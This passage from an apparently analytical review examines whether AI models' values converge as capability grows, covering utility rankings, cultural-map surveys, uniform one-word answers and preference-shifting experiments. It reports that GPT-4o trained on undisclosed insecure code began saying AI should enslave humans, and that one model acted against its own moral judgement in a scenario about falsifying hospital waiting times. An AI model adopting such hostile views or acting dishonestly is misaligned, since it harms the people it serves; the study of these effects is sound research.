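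The rankings could still be meaningful despite this result. A model might doubt that the sponsor exists, or might have learned to do equally good work for any acceptable cause, whatever its preferences. Zhou and Ackerman also describe earlier research in which preferences did predict models' advice about donations and which requests they refused. But anyone who treats measured utilities as final goals has to explain why a model shows no sign of working towards them. If they aren't goals, their growing similarity is weak evidence that capable agents come to share goals.

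### Models on the cultural map

Several researchers have put World Values Survey questions to language models and plotted the answers on the same cultural map as countries. This seems to allow a direct comparison between convergence in societies and in AI. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026) did this in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* with 12 models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6, four Chinese models and one built for Arabic speakers. They asked the ten questions behind the map in 30 wordings.

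Two of the twelve models refused too many questions to be placed on the map. The other ten were all on the side that favours self-expression, which agrees with earlier findings that models give broadly Western answers. However, their exact positions were unreliable. Changing only the tone of the instructions moved Mistral 7B by 2.4 units, which is comparable to the distance between countries. For 42 percent of model-question pairs, variation from wording and random sampling was larger than the typical difference between models.

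This last figure, the ratio of noise to differences between models, could be high because the noise is large or because the models are similar. If every model held the same values, the ratio would be very high even in a careful survey. The shifts with tone show that noise is a problem here, but the ratio alone can't distinguish large noise from similar values.

Neither capability nor national origin alone explains the positions well, either. In the plain wording, two small Qwen 2.5 models scored far higher on secular values than any country, while a larger model from the same family scored slightly towards the traditional end. GPT-4o was further from GPT-4o mini, made by the same company, than from the Chinese model Yi 6B. The positions are too unstable for the map to be used to measure whether models' values are converging.

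### What makes models alike

Models could agree because they learn from the same text, because developers then train them in similar ways, because they imitate one another, or because capability itself leads to certain preferences. These causes are hard to separate because they tend to increase together.

Mazeika and colleagues suspect that shared training data makes models' preferences similar, which could also explain why the similarity increases with capability. If developers each drew 10 percent of the same pool of text at random, about 10 percent of one developer's text would also appear in another's. If they each drew 90 percent, the overlap would be about 90 percent. Developers generally make models more capable partly by training them on more text, so more capable models would share more of their training data.

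They support this explanation by analogy, arguing that because large models' internal representations of facts grow more alike, the models' evaluations may too. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) weakens the analogy. On one measure of similarity between internal representations, models scored 0.864 before training, when their weights were still random, and 0.612 afterwards. Much of the similarity therefore came from the models' common design, and training reduced it. The remaining similarity may reflect shared data and design without any shared picture of reality, let alone shared values.

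AI models can agree almost completely on trivial matters, where greater insight can't explain the agreement. Parikh asked 105 models, including GPT-6.1 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, for one-word answers to prompts such as "Name a tree." They said "oak" 95 percent of the time, though oak is no better an answer than elm. When asked to pick a word, they said "serendipity" 46 percent of the time. Their answers were more uniform than people's in 18 of the 20 categories where a comparison was possible. They agreed much less when asked to name a virtue, and the most common answer, honesty, got only 23 percent.

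How often words appear in ordinary text explains little of this. If models had chosen among the same answers in proportion to how common the words are, the favourite in each category would have received about 12 percent of answers on average, but it received 63 percent. The type of training mattered more. Parikh examined three sets of models saved at successive stages of training, and the largest move towards the common answers came when developers first trained them to imitate example responses. Bhatia and colleagues found that the same stage mostly sets a model's opinions on topics such as immigration. Heavily post-trained models from the major companies gave the most uniform answers, while lightly trained models gave the least uniform.

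Imitation may contribute too. Developers train some models on other models' answers, and a growing share of the web is model-written text. Both would pass on arbitrary habits as well as values. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) compared which sentences models and human readers chose to highlight in 120 web documents. Agreement between models rose with size, but more strongly with recency. On the paper's scale, two models from 2024 agreed at 0.056 and two from 2026 at 0.178. Models' agreement with readers also rose, but stopped at about the level found between two readers, while agreement between models kept rising. Imitation would produce this pattern, but so would developers adopting one another's methods, or some effect of capability, since newer models are also more capable.

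If capability alone drove agreement, each company's newer models should keep getting more alike. Parikh found no such trend across the major companies after separating small, cheap models from large ones. GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen models did become more conventional in their one-word answers over successive releases, as did Claude models until the fifth generation, when they became more distinctive again. This shows that agreement between models can fall as they improve, but it is only weak evidence against capability making values converge, because one-word answers aren't values.

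Wang and colleagues offer the best reason to doubt that training explains everything. Companies want models to do tedious work, yet the models avoided it. The models also preferred abstract questions like those in their free essays to the practical ones people usually ask. Nobody seems to have trained for these tastes on purpose, and models from ten companies share them. They could still be side effects of shared text and similar training. The researchers had no base models (models before post-training), so they couldn't tell when in training the tastes appeared.

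### Changing values while capability stays the same

Experiments that change a model's preferences without making it much more or less capable give clearer evidence about how far capability determines preferences. Mazeika and colleagues used language models to simulate an assembly of citizens, with profiles drawn from US census data, and trained Llama 3.1 8B to match the assembly's choices. The model's agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 73.2 to 90.6 percent on choices held back for testing. On open-ended questions, it gave the answer it ranked highest slightly less often than before (30.0 percent of the time, down from 36.6), so its answers didn't follow its new preferences more consistently than they had followed its old ones.

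Training on a narrow task can also shift a model's values broadly. Betley and colleagues, whose 2025 work Zhou and Ackerman cite, trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws that the assistant didn't mention to the user. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to unrelated questions, such as that AI should enslave humans. On a selected set of questions, it gave such answers about 20 percent of the time, while the original model never did. The effect disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a class. The model seems to have learned something about the character of the assistant in the examples, as well as how to write insecure code.

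*Principled Under Pressure* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) compared two models that started from the same Llama 3.1 weights. Meta post-trained one, and the research institute Ai2 post-trained the other, called Tulu 3. In one scenario, a hospital administrator can falsify waiting times to win a bonus that pays for three jobs, including her own. Each model judged what the administrator should do and, in a separate conversation, took her place and acted. Under pressure of this kind, Meta's model sometimes did what it had judged to be wrong, while Tulu 3 showed no detectable gap between judgement and action. The difference must come from post-training, because everything before it was the same.

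The same model can give different answers in different languages. Lu, Song and Zhang, whose 2025 research Wang and colleagues cite, found that GPT's answers put more weight on a person's ties to others in Chinese and more on independence in English. They found a similar difference in ERNIE, a Chinese model. A model has the same weights in both languages, so its general capability can't explain the difference, although it may be somewhat more fluent in one. But according to Trhlik and colleagues, the utilities in the original 2025 experiment stayed coherent when the researchers translated the questions into seven languages. Cultural attitudes may depend more on language than a preference for less poverty does.

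These experiments show that models of similar capability can have quite different preferences, at least up to the strength of GPT-4o. They support the buildability reading of orthogonality more than they count against the convergence claim, because in most of them someone deliberately changed a model's preferences. Greater capability could still make models' preferences more alike when nobody intervenes. The experiment suggested earlier, with small and large models trained on contrasting texts, could test this too, if researchers compared the models before post-training and corrected for the noise in the weaker models' answers. Today's more capable commercial models also share more training text and have similar post-training, which could explain the rise in agreement at least as well as capability does.
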